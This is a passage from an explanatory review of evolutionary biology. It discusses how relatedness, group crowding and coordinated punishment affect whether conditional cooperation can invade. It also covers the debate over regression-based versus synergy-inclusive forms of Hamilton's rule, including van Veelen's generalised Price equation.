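| 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | −0.48 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | −0.82 | 0.74 |
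| 1 | −0.90 | 0.84 |

At Q = −1, the benefit b disappears from the condition and cooperators would need relatedness above 1, which is impossible. Schonmann and Boyd checked Q in simulations of a million groups. For L = 0.5, the formula predicts Q = −0.82, and they measured −0.80 in groups of about 20, −0.82 in groups of 80 and −0.83 in groups of 320.

This resembles Taylor's result, but the cause is different. Taylor's b counts offspring before they compete for places, so current competition cancels the help immediately. Schonmann and Boyd's b counts offspring that survive to adulthood, and the crowding comes from help that earlier generations gave. In their terms, Taylor's model has Q = 0 because its groups cannot grow. A biologist measuring the benefit of helping therefore needs to know whether it counts newborns or survivors.

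### When more rounds cannot help

Crowding also affects the rule for repeated games. A lone cooperator hardly changes the size of its group, so v0 stays the same. At the threshold, however, one must replace vθ with

vθ + Q × (average payoff of all group members at the threshold).

The payoffs of defectors now matter even when cooperators are rare, because defectors who benefit from cooperation also crowd the group.

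In the simulated game, where a cooperator gains 0.7 at the threshold and a defector gains 1, the average payoff at a threshold of 20% is 0.94. With 5% migration and relatedness of 0.116, as in the first row of the simulation results, the rule gives:

| Strength of local regulation | Payoff at the threshold after crowding | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.07 | No number is enough |

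Once Q is below about −0.74, a cooperator in a group at the threshold loses more from crowding than it gains from cooperation, so extra rounds only increase its losses. Schonmann and Boyd confirmed in simulations that cooperators could not invade in this case. If Q is between zero and a tenth of this critical value, crowding raises the required number of rounds by only about 11% at most.

Crowding cannot make invasion impossible if cooperators gain more than defectors at the threshold and Q is above −1. Cooperators could gain more if they can keep most of the benefit. In a public goods game they can't, so how a species regulates group size matters. The earlier calculations of rounds and relatedness for large groups assume Q = 0, the most favourable case.

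### Relatedness among hunter-gatherers

*Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups* points out that every model of how human sociality evolved makes some assumption about relatedness, even if only implicitly. Boyd and colleagues asked whether human foragers are related closely enough for conditional cooperation to start. In their model, people live in bands of roughly 10 to 50 that form at random from a larger ethnolinguistic group, so relatedness within a band equals relatedness within the larger group. Members of the larger group share a language and other cultural markers. It has several hundred to a few thousand members and receives few migrants.

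A classic description of foragers assumes groups of 500 people with 5% migration per generation, which gives relatedness of about 0.02. Two genetic estimates for contemporary foragers are about 0.01 and 0.07. These figures seem close to each other, but they lead to very different conclusions. For b = 4 and c = 1, with the benefit shared by all members including the contributor, the probabilities in the model imply that cooperators need about this many rounds:

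| Relatedness | Bands of 10, at least 3 must cooperate | Bands of 40, at least 10 must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 400 | 5 million |
| 0.02 | 96 | 37,000 |
| 0.07 | 7 | 56 |

With the running example's less favourable benefit of 3, cooperation in bands of ten yields a net gain only if at least four members contribute. At that threshold, cooperators need about 31 rounds if r = 0.07 and about 1,000 if r = 0.02.

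Boyd and colleagues consider 100 rounds reasonable for common activities such as sharing food, but less plausible for rare ones such as warfare. Strategies that require 80% of the band to cooperate invade much less easily. They can invade bands of ten if relatedness is about 0.1 and there are around 100 rounds, but in bands of 40 they would need a very large number of rounds. Conditional cooperation among foragers could therefore have started in small bands, or with fairly high relatedness and a low threshold.

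Boyd and colleagues call these results a best case because they assume that local competition is weak compared with migration. The assumption that bands form at random seems less serious, because the distribution of cooperators is very similar when more than half of a band's members move to other bands each generation. Stronger selection would probably make cooperation harder to start. If selection changed groups faster than migration and drift did, cooperators would compete mainly within their own ethnolinguistic group, where random bands make them no more likely than anyone else to meet cooperators.

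Present-day foragers may also be a poor guide to the past. Kristensen, Ohtsuki and Chisholm (2022), in *Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies*, suggest that cooperation first spread when people interacted mostly with family, then persisted as they dealt with more strangers. In their model, which has no repeated interactions, people hunt in groups of eight, and a hunt succeeds only if enough of them take part. A successful hunter gains 2, and someone who shares the meat without hunting gains 3. If four hunters are enough and a failed hunt costs each hunter 0.5, cooperators who are already common can persist even among strangers. If the hunt needs five hunters and failure costs 1, cooperation disappears once groups contain too few relatives. The model leaves out local competition, so cooperation may have been harder to start than it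 suggests.

Relatedness can also be higher for behaviour that people learn. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* compares 49 cultural traits in 759 people, including members of the Turkana, a pastoralist people in East Africa. Differences between ethnolinguistic groups accounted for 9% to 21% of the variation, and in large groups this share roughly equals relatedness for cultural traits. With a threshold of 25%, raising r from 0.07 to 0.2 lowers the bracket in Schonmann and Boyd's rule from 45 to about 2. But these figures are averages over many traits, and a tendency to cooperate might not spread the same way.

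### Why punishment may be easier to start

A low threshold makes it easier for conditional cooperators to invade, but it also lets defectors benefit from other people's contributions. According to Boyd and colleagues, the population usually settles at a mixture of the two types, with fewer cooperators if the threshold is low. Schonmann and Boyd compare this with public radio in the United States, which a small fraction of listeners pay for. Conditional cooperation cannot easily explain activities in which nearly everyone takes part. Schonmann and Boyd give the example of Turkana warfare, in which virtually all the men participate although no formal institutions force them to.

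Punishment can separate these two effects, because a few people who punish defectors can make a whole group cooperate. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models punishers who first give up some payoff to signal that they are willing to punish. If enough others signal too, the punishers cooperate and jointly punish anyone who defects. Otherwise they do neither, and lose only the payoff they gave up to signal. Nonpunishers defect at first but cooperate after being punished.

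Each punisher's cost also falls as more people join in. In the main version of the model, with groups of 18, a lone punisher would bear a cost of 1.5c per defector punished, where c is the cost of cooperating. With four punishers, each would bear about 0.09c per defector. Punishing all 17 other members would therefore cost a lone punisher 25.5c, while punishing the other 14 would cost each of four punishers about 1.3c.

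Games in this model last 25 rounds on average. When group members are unrelated, rare punishers cannot invade, because a lone punisher loses payoff by signaling and nobody signals back. With relatedness of 0.07 and b = 4c, they invade if the threshold for punishing is one, two or three other punishers. The population then settles at a mixture of punishers and nonpunishers. At a threshold of three, only four of the 18 group members need to punish, but groups still obtain about two thirds of the largest gains from cooperation possible at higher thresholds.

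In the running example, punishers can invade in much shorter games than conditional cooperators can. Suppose relatedness is 0.07 in a large group and the first round costs each punisher 1. If at least a fifth of the group are punishers, everyone cooperates from the second round and gains 2 per round. Ignoring the later costs of punishment, punishers can invade when the game lasts about 11 rounds, or about 40 rounds if the first round costs 4. Conditional cooperators need more than 1,200 rounds even with the most favourable threshold, because they must make up at least a third of the group before cooperating gives them a net benefit.

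### Objections to the punishment argument

The argument depends on favourable parameter values. When b = 2c, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles find that punishers cannot invade at any threshold, even with relatedness of 0.07, the higher of the two genetic estimates for foragers. However, their model assumes that a punisher's companions share its strategy independently of one another, an assumption Boyd has since rejected. In groups of 18, the chance that at least three of a punisher's 17 companions share its strategy is 11% under this assumption and 16% with the beta distribution. Correcting the assumption therefore helps punishers, especially those with a higher threshold.

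Crowding increases the number of rounds punishers need to invade. If punishers and nonpunishers both gain 2 per round in a cooperative group, a crowding factor of −0.82 reduces this gain to about 0.36. Punishers in the running example would need about 55 rounds instead of 11. Given enough rounds, they could still invade, because nonpunishers also cooperate and gain no more than punishers do. If punishers also had continuing costs, they would need more rounds, and strong enough crowding could make invasion impossible.

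Large groups raise further problems. Powers and Lehmann (2016), in *When is bigger better?*, point out that if the threshold is a fraction of the group, larger groups need more punishers. Larger groups also have more people to monitor, and a given investment in punishment affects each defector less because it is spread over more of them. Relatedness also falls roughly in proportion to the number of reproducing individuals in a group. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles report that punishers can still invade in groups of 72, and at lower relatedness, but only if the ratio of benefit to cost is somewhat higher.

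In this model, people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others, known as second-order free riders, replace the nonpunishers. A familiar objection is that they should outcompete the punishers, but punishers survive because some groups have exactly as many as they need. If one punisher in such a group stopped punishing, cooperation would end and that individual would lose too. Liars, who signal but never punish, are a more direct threat, and signaling must reduce fitness enough to keep them out. That reduction also makes it harder for honest punishers to invade.

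Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, argue that modest punishment can produce much cooperation without group selection. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, ask whether the result depends on the choice of strategies. They let players support institutions that punish defectors, institutions that punish cooperators, both or neither. Players could also stay out of the game. Groups of five formed at random in a population of 50, and selection was strong. When players couldn't see which institutions existed, allowing them to punish cooperators reduced cooperation by about six percentage points.

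When players could see the institutions, punishment of cooperators no longer threatened cooperation. The population settled at a mixture in which 23% of players supported an institution against defectors and the rest cooperated only if one existed. As a result, 73% of groups had an institution. If an institution needed two supporters, the share of supporters rose to 43%, and 72% of groups had an institution.

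In this model, punishment can start among unrelated players. Players who would cooperate only under an institution behave like defectors while none exists, so they can drift into a population of defectors. Once they are common, a single supporter of an institution can make the whole group cooperate. In García and Traulsen's main example, that supporter earns 1.3, compared with 0 for players in groups without an institution. This works because one player's contribution can sustain an institution that reliably punishes defectors in a group of five, which is much less plausible for a band of 40.

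## Keeping Hamilton's rule true by redefining its terms

Hamilton's rule often gives the wrong answer for repeated games when b and c are the benefit and cost of a single act. One solution is to replace the rule with a condition that suits the game. Another is to keep the inequality rb > c but redefine r, b or c so that it is always correct.

This choice became a public dispute in 2010, when Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson wrote in *Nature* that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". In reply, 137 researchers accused them of misunderstanding evolutionary theory. Birch, in *Hamilton’s Rule and its Discontents*, points out that the two sides defined b and c differently. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson took them from the payoffs of a game, so the rule fails whenever payoffs are not additive. Their opponents defined them as statistical averages over a population, which guarantees that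 the rule holds.

### Counting help received instead of shared genes

Cooperators benefit from living with relatives because relatives help them, so one could measure that help directly. In 1985, Queller replaced the association between partners' genes with the association between an individual's genes and its partner's behaviour. Fletcher and Zwick apply this idea to tit-for-tat by replacing r with a ratio of how much more help tit-for-tat players receive than defectors do to how much more they give.

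Suppose partners are unrelated and a fraction p of the population plays tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player receives help in all T rounds from a fellow tit-for-tat player and never from a defector, which averages pT. A defector receives help once from a tit-for-tat player, which averages p. Tit-for-tat players therefore receive p(T − 1) more help than defectors do. They give help T times to each other and once to a defector, or 1 + p(T − 1) times on average, while defectors give none. The coefficient that replaces relatedness is

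p(T − 1) / [p(T − 1) + 1].

In the running example, the redefined relatedness is 0.08 when 1% of the population plays tit-for-tat and 0.82 when half does. It equals c/b = 1/3 exactly at p = 1/18, the frequency that tit-for-tat must exceed to spread among unrelated partners. The redefined rule is therefore correct even though genetic relatedness is zero.

The redefined rule is also correct when partners are relatives. For a rare tit-for-tat player, the coefficient becomes rT/[1 + r(T − 1)], which exceeds 1/3 when r exceeds 1/21. With r = 0.05 it is 0.34, about seven times the genetic relatedness. Dividing by the help given is necessary because tit-for-tat players who receive more help also give more.

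Fletcher and Zwick conclude that kin selection and reciprocity rely on the same mechanism, in which carriers of a helping trait get enough help from others to make up for the cost of helping. Their approach also covers partners of different species, such as cleaner fish and the fish they clean. In one of their simulations, members of two species meet in random pairs for four rounds. Helping costs a member of the first species 2 and gives its partner 1.5, while in the second species it costs 0.1 and gives the partner 5. Tit-for-tat starts at 20% in the first species and 10% in the second.

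Tit-for-tat at first declines in the species that gives up more to help, because too few of its partners reciprocate. But it spreads in the other species, and once it exceeds 22% there, it is favored in both, and eventually everyone cooperates. Hamilton's rule predicts this only if b is the benefit that carriers receive (5) rather than the benefit they provide (1.5). This departs greatly from Hamilton, who counted an actor's effects on its relatives.

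The shared mechanism also obscures a difference crucial for invasion. Relatives provide extra help to a cooperator however rare its strategy is, but the extra help from reciprocity alone disappears as p approaches zero.

The new coefficient is also harder to know in advance than genetic relatedness, because it depends on the strategies and the length of the game. If 4% of a population of unrelated individuals plays tit-for-tat, increasing the expected number of rounds from 10 to 20 raises the coefficient from 0.26 to 0.43, even though nobody's chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player changes.

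Fletcher and Zwick show that treating the whole relationship as a single encounter with synergy gives the same inequality. Someone who saw only the pairs and their numbers of offspring couldn't distinguish ten rounds of conditional help from one joint act with an unusually large reward. With this lifetime accounting, tit-for-tat in the running example has a cost of 1, a benefit of 3 and a synergy of 18. The question is where the 18 belongs in Hamilton's rule.

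### Fitting a straight line to fitness

Queller's *A general model for kin selection* (1992) keeps r as a measure of genetic association but finds b and c by linear regression, which fits the best straight-line formula to the fitness of everyone in the population. Andy Gardner, Stuart West and Geoff Wild defended this version of the rule in 2011 as a fully general law.

In the repeated game, let g be 1 for a tit-for-tat player and 0 for a defector, and let g′ be the same for the player's partner. The player's lifetime payoff is exactly −cg + bg′ + dgg′, where d is the synergy. The product gg′ is 1 only if both play tit-for-tat. Linear regression has no term for this product, so it approximates the product as βg + βg′ plus a constant.

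Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with g, and this determines β. The covariance of gg′ with g is p(1 − p)[r + (1 − r)p]. The covariance of βg + βg′ with g is p(1 − p)(1 + r)β. These must be equal, so

β = [r + (1 − r)p] / (1 + r).

The fitted cost is therefore c − dβ and the fitted benefit is b + dβ. Putting them into Hamilton's rule gives r(b + dβ) > c − dβ, which rearranges to the exact condition for tit-for-tat to increase, rb − c + [r + (1 − r)p]d > 0. With r = 0.05, the running example gives:

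| Share playing tit-for-tat | Fitted cost | Fitted benefit | Relatedness × benefit − cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.14 | 3.86 | 0.05 |
| 1% | −0.02 | 4.02 | 0.22 |
| 50% | −8 | 12 | 8.6 |

The last column is always the true payoff advantage of tit-for-tat, so the rule always gives the right direction of selection. But biologists also use the sign of the cost to classify helping as altruism if the cost is positive, or mutual benefit if it is negative. In this example, tit-for-tat changes from altruism to mutual benefit when its share passes 0.9%, although the players follow the same strategy.

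Some change in classification is reasonable, since the expected payoff from cooperating with a stranger rises as reciprocators become common. But the point at which the classification changes depends on how one divides the synergy. In the version that Marshall uses to define strong altruism, the cost is what a tit-for-tat player would lose if its partners were unrelated. When r = 0.05 and 2% of the population plays tit-for-tat, that cost is 0.64, so tit-for-tat counts as altruistic. In the regression version, the cost is −0.18, so tit-for-tat counts as mutually beneficial. Both versions give the same total advantage of 0.39.

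Regression assigns half of the expected synergy to each partner. Birch finds this at least plausible when an effect depends equally on two individuals, and it suits two tit-for-tat players, since neither could sustain cooperation alone. Geoff Wild and Stuart West reach a similar division in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, published in November 2026. They ask whether cooperation is more common than defection in the long run under weak selection. Apart from terms for local competition, their cost is c − d/2 and their benefit is b + d/2. Regression gives the same values when half of the population plays tit-for-tat, because β is then 1/2 whatever the relatedness.

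In a large population with complete mixing, relatedness and the competition terms disappear from Wild and West's condition, leaving d > 2c. The running example then requires more than two rounds, the same result as comparing fixation probabilities directly. So the regression approach can give useful results about repeated games if one first calculates the synergy.

### Keeping costs and benefits fixed

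Queller's 1985 paper also contains a version that gives synergy its own term. For tit-for-tat against always defect, it is

rb + [r + (1 − r)p]d > c.

This is again the exact condition, but the cost, benefit and synergy now stay at 1, 3 and 18 whatever the population looks like. Population structure affects the condition only through r and through r + (1 − r)p, the probability that a tit-for-tat player has a partner of its own type. Van Veelen's reply to Marshall, *A rule is not a rule if it changes* (2011), describes Queller's rule as general for games with two players and two strategies.

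*The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) extends this approach to a family of rules. It starts from the Price equation, an accounting identity that George Price published in 1970. If offspring inherit their parent's strategy exactly, then by this equation the change in the frequency of tit-for-tat, multiplied by average fitness, equals the covariance between fitness and g. This means that a strategy spreads if its carriers have above-average fitness.

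Now fit any statistical model to fitness by least squares, as long as it includes a constant and a term for the individual's own strategy. The errors are uncorrelated with g, so replacing actual fitness with fitted fitness leaves the covariance unchanged. The Price equation therefore remains true for every such model, even a very bad one. Van Veelen calls this the generalised Price equation. Each model produces its own rule for when a trait spreads, and three of these rules apply naturally to tit-for-tat. With r = 0.05, their coefficients are:

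| Terms in the fitness model | Resulting rule | Tit-for-tat very rare | Half play tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own strategy | Advantage > 0 | Advantage 0.05 | Advantage 8.6 |
| Own and partner's strategies | Hamilton's rule, regression form | Cost 0.14, benefit 3.86 | Cost −8, benefit 12 |
| Both strategies and their product | Queller's rule | Cost 1, benefit 3, synergy 18 | Cost 1, benefit 3, synergy 18 |

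All three rules always give the right direction of selection, so getting the direction right is not a reason to prefer Hamilton's. For social behaviour, biologists do not use the rule in the top row, because it merges a cooperator's own sacrifice with the help it gets from relatives. Van Veelen argues that the same objection applies to merging synergy with costs and benefits.

Van Veelen chooses among the rules by checking whether their coefficients stay constant when the composition of the population changes. Queller's rule passes this test for tit-for-tat, but the regression form of Hamilton's rule does not. The regression form does pass in a one-round donation game, because that game has no synergy. Queller's rule would also work there, with its extra coefficient equal to zero.

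Leaving a term out of a regression can make the remaining coefficients misleading. Van Veelen simulated 27,500 parents with trait values x from 0 to 1, whose expected number of offspring was 1 + x². A straight-line fit gave a coefficient of 0.98 for x, although the true linear effect was zero. Adding a squared term gave estimates of 0.04 for the linear effect and 0.94 for the squared one, close to the true values of 0 and 1. The Price equation held exactly in both cases, so it could not be used to detect that the straight line was wrong.

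For repeated games, the choice of form matters when one applies results from one population to another. Suppose a biologist measures payoffs in a population where half play tit-for-tat, then asks whether tit-for-tat could invade a population of defectors. The regression form gives a cost of −8 and a benefit of 12. If these values also held among the defectors, tit-for-tat could invade without any relatedness. Queller's form gives a cost of 1, a benefit of 3 and a synergy term of 18, which give the correct condition for invasion, r > 1/21.

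Even these three numbers are constant only if tit-for-tat and always defect are the only strategies. Suppose partners are unrelated and half of the players who don't use tit-for-tat are unconditional cooperators. Comparing tit-for-tat with all other players then gives a cost of 0.5, a benefit of 1.5 and a synergy of 9. By van Veelen's test, such a change in the numbers is a sign that the model needs to distinguish between the other strategies, but it doesn't show which further strategies mutation might produce.

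### One principle or many predictions

The best argument for the regression form is that it connects different cases. Birch notes that some philosophers value explanations that unify many processes, even if they do not improve prediction. On this view, it is informative that a social trait spreads when its effect on its carrier's fitness, plus the effect of the partner's trait weighted by relatedness, is positive. Researchers can solve a model by any convenient method and then compare it with others in these terms. In *Expanded Social Fitness and Hamilton's Rule for Kin, Kith, and Kind* (2011), Queller similarly treats kinship as one of several important associations that an expanded inclusive fitness can include.

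Critics object that a rule cannot explain any outcome if it fits every possible one. Birch answers that although the mathematical identity is always true, its causal interpretation can be false. A regression coefficient may reflect a real effect of an individual's genes, or only a correlation with something the model leaves out. The claim that the fitted costs and benefits are real effects is therefore not a tautology.

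This defence also gives a reason to prefer Hamilton's rule to the rule based only on an individual's own strategy, which Birch calls Robertson's rule. Robertson's rule attributes to a tit-for-tat player the help that its partner chose to give. Hamilton's rule separates the two partners' contributions, at least if one accepts dividing their synergy evenly. The same reasoning, though, favours Queller's rule, which separates the effects more fully.

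Wild and West emphasise a practical advantage of inclusive fitness. Because inclusive fitness counts only the effects that an individual can change by its own behaviour, biologists can ask what an animal appears designed to achieve without modelling all its genes. They illustrate this with traits such as dispersal and the ratio of sons to daughters. They also appeal to evolution by small steps, but this argument does not cover a mutation that produces full tit-for-tat at once.

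The regression form is weakest at prediction. Birch gives an example in which cooperating benefits the actor by 2 and its partner by 4, but each loses a further 8 if both cooperate. When a tenth of the population cooperates, raising relatedness from 0.25 to 0.5 changes the net effect on cooperation from +0.4 to −0.4. Higher relatedness makes cooperators meet each other more often, which is harmful here, and this changes the fitted costs and benefits. At a relatedness of 0.25, selection also switches from favouring cooperation to opposing it as the frequency of cooperators rises from 10% to 50%.

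Tit-for-tat avoids both problems because its synergy is positive. But where relatedness is too low for tit-for-tat to invade, the regression form still gives a different result once tit-for-tat passes its barrier.

Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013) reject the claims that the regression method predicts the direction of selection, reveals its causes and provides a universal principle of design. They argue that one can analyse social mutations without any part of inclusive fitness theory. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, explains that regression adds no prediction when applied to data, because one must know how the trait's frequency changed before fitting the coefficients. Allen adds that van Veelen's method doesn't predict this change either, but its coefficients describe the interaction better.

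In a model, the rules of the game determine the payoffs before any selection takes place. The values 1, 3 and 18 come from b, c and T, and we can use them with an estimate of r to predict whether tit-for-tat can invade. The regression form gives the same answer, but it also requires the frequency of tit-for-tat.

### What happens to the coefficients in groups

The regression form is even more complicated in groups. For a project that succeeds only if enough members contribute, rare cooperators invade when bP > c, where P is the probability that a cooperator's group reaches the threshold. Boyd and Schonmann calculate the regression coefficients to find out how Hamilton's rule can give this condition when average relatedness doesn't determine P.

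The simplest case is a large group, where one individual hardly affects whether the project succeeds. When cooperators are rare, the regression cost is c and the regression benefit is bP/r, where P is the probability of success. Multiplying this benefit by relatedness r gives bP, so r cancels.

Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.1, and the project succeeds if at least a fifth of the members contribute. In one population, half of the cooperators live in groups where 20% cooperate, and the other half have no fellow cooperators. P is then 0.5, the regression benefit is 15, and cooperators can invade because 0.1 × 15 exceeds 1. In another population, a tenth of the cooperators live only with cooperators, and the rest have no fellow cooperators. P is then 0.1, the regression benefit is 3, and cooperators cannot invade. The project and the average relatedness are the same in both populations, but the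 "benefit" differs by a factor of five.

Boyd and Schonmann's general formulas are longer and omit the payoffs of defectors who share groups with cooperators. The omission changes the separate coefficients but cancels in the sum that Hamilton's rule uses. It therefore doesn't affect their conclusion that one must already know how cooperators are distributed across groups to calculate the regression coefficients. They accept that both approaches are mathematically equivalent and call the choice a matter of taste, but think that in this case regression "conceals more than it reveals".

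Van Veelen's family of rules also extends to groups, but it needs more terms. Consider the repeated public goods game in groups of three, with conditional cooperators who continue only if both others contribute. With ten expected rounds, a rare cooperator earns −1 if neither of the others is a cooperator, 0.5 if one is and 20 if both are. Each fellow cooperator adds 1.5, and having two adds a further 18. Cooperators invade if

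3r + 18P₂ > 1,

where P₂ is the probability that both other members are cooperators. With 25% migration, r is 0.30 and P₂ is 0.145, so the left-hand side is about 3.5. In a one-round game it would be only 0.9, and cooperators could not invade.

This version keeps the payoffs separate from population structure and shows what one needs to know besides average relatedness. In a group of 50, however, describing a sharp threshold exactly may require up to 49 terms. It is then easier to average the payoffs over the whole distribution of cooperators, as in the viability condition.

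### Reactions to van Veelen's rules

The journal *eLife* called van Veelen's paper a landmark and published it with the reviews and his replies. One reviewer thought the paper might be a step towards reconciliation, since one of the harshest critics of inclusive fitness was now proposing a version of it. The reviewer also thought van Veelen had overstated how completely biologists abandoned Queller's 1985 approach, because several theoretical studies had kept using additional terms.

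Another reviewer objected that Hamilton's rule is already general and exact, so van Veelen was trying to improve an approximation that did not exist. Van Veelen replied that the regression form is exact for every population, but so are all the other rules in the family, and that the extra generality comes from the choice of fitness model. A third reviewer agreed that the original manuscript had already made this clear. In the University of Amsterdam's *The science of sacrifice* (2025), van Veelen concludes that both sides of the debate were "partly right".

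The reviews also raised the question of what makes a model wrong. François Rousset had argued in 2015 that leaving out synergy does not make the regression misspecified, because its errors average zero and are uncorrelated with either partner's genes. Van Veelen replied that least squares guarantees this for the variables in any model, even one that ignores partners altogether. The errors can still be correlated with the omitted synergy term, which is the product of the two partners' strategies.

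The running example shows how large these errors can be. If partners are unrelated and half of the population plays tit-for-tat, the straight-line fit gives:

| Player and partner | Actual payoff | Fitted payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat with tit-for-tat | 20 | 15.5 |
| Tit-for-tat with always defect | −1 | 3.5 |
| Always defect with tit-for-tat | 3 | 7.5 |
| Always defect with always defect | 0 | −4.5 |

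The fit gives the correct direction of selection because its errors average zero for each strategy. But every fitted payoff is wrong by 4.5, and two defectors who neither help nor harm each other appear to lose 4.5 each. In a model, where the actual payoffs are known, there seems to be little reason to prefer this description.

The choice is less clear for field data. One reviewer doubted that biologists could estimate so many additional coefficients, as they rarely estimate even the three in Hamilton's rule. They more often compare populations or species to see whether relatedness affects cooperation, which tests the central idea of kin selection without separating additive effects from synergy. Van Veelen agrees that such comparisons can remain useful, but considers it pointless to test whether the regression form of Hamilton's rule holds, because no data could violate it. The review reply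 applies this criticism to all 12 studies in a 2014 survey of explicit tests.

Wild and West, who defend inclusive fitness, accept Queller's older approach of adding a separate synergy term as one of several ways to handle non-additive payoffs, each with its own advantages, but they do not cite van Veelen's 2025 paper. They still prefer to divide synergy between the actor and the recipient because that procedure is simple.

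Estimating the extra coefficient for tit-for-tat and always defect would require only the average lifetime payoffs of the four possible pairings. It would be harder to find a population in which both strategies are common enough to observe, and to tell a defector from a tit-for-tat player whose partner has defected.
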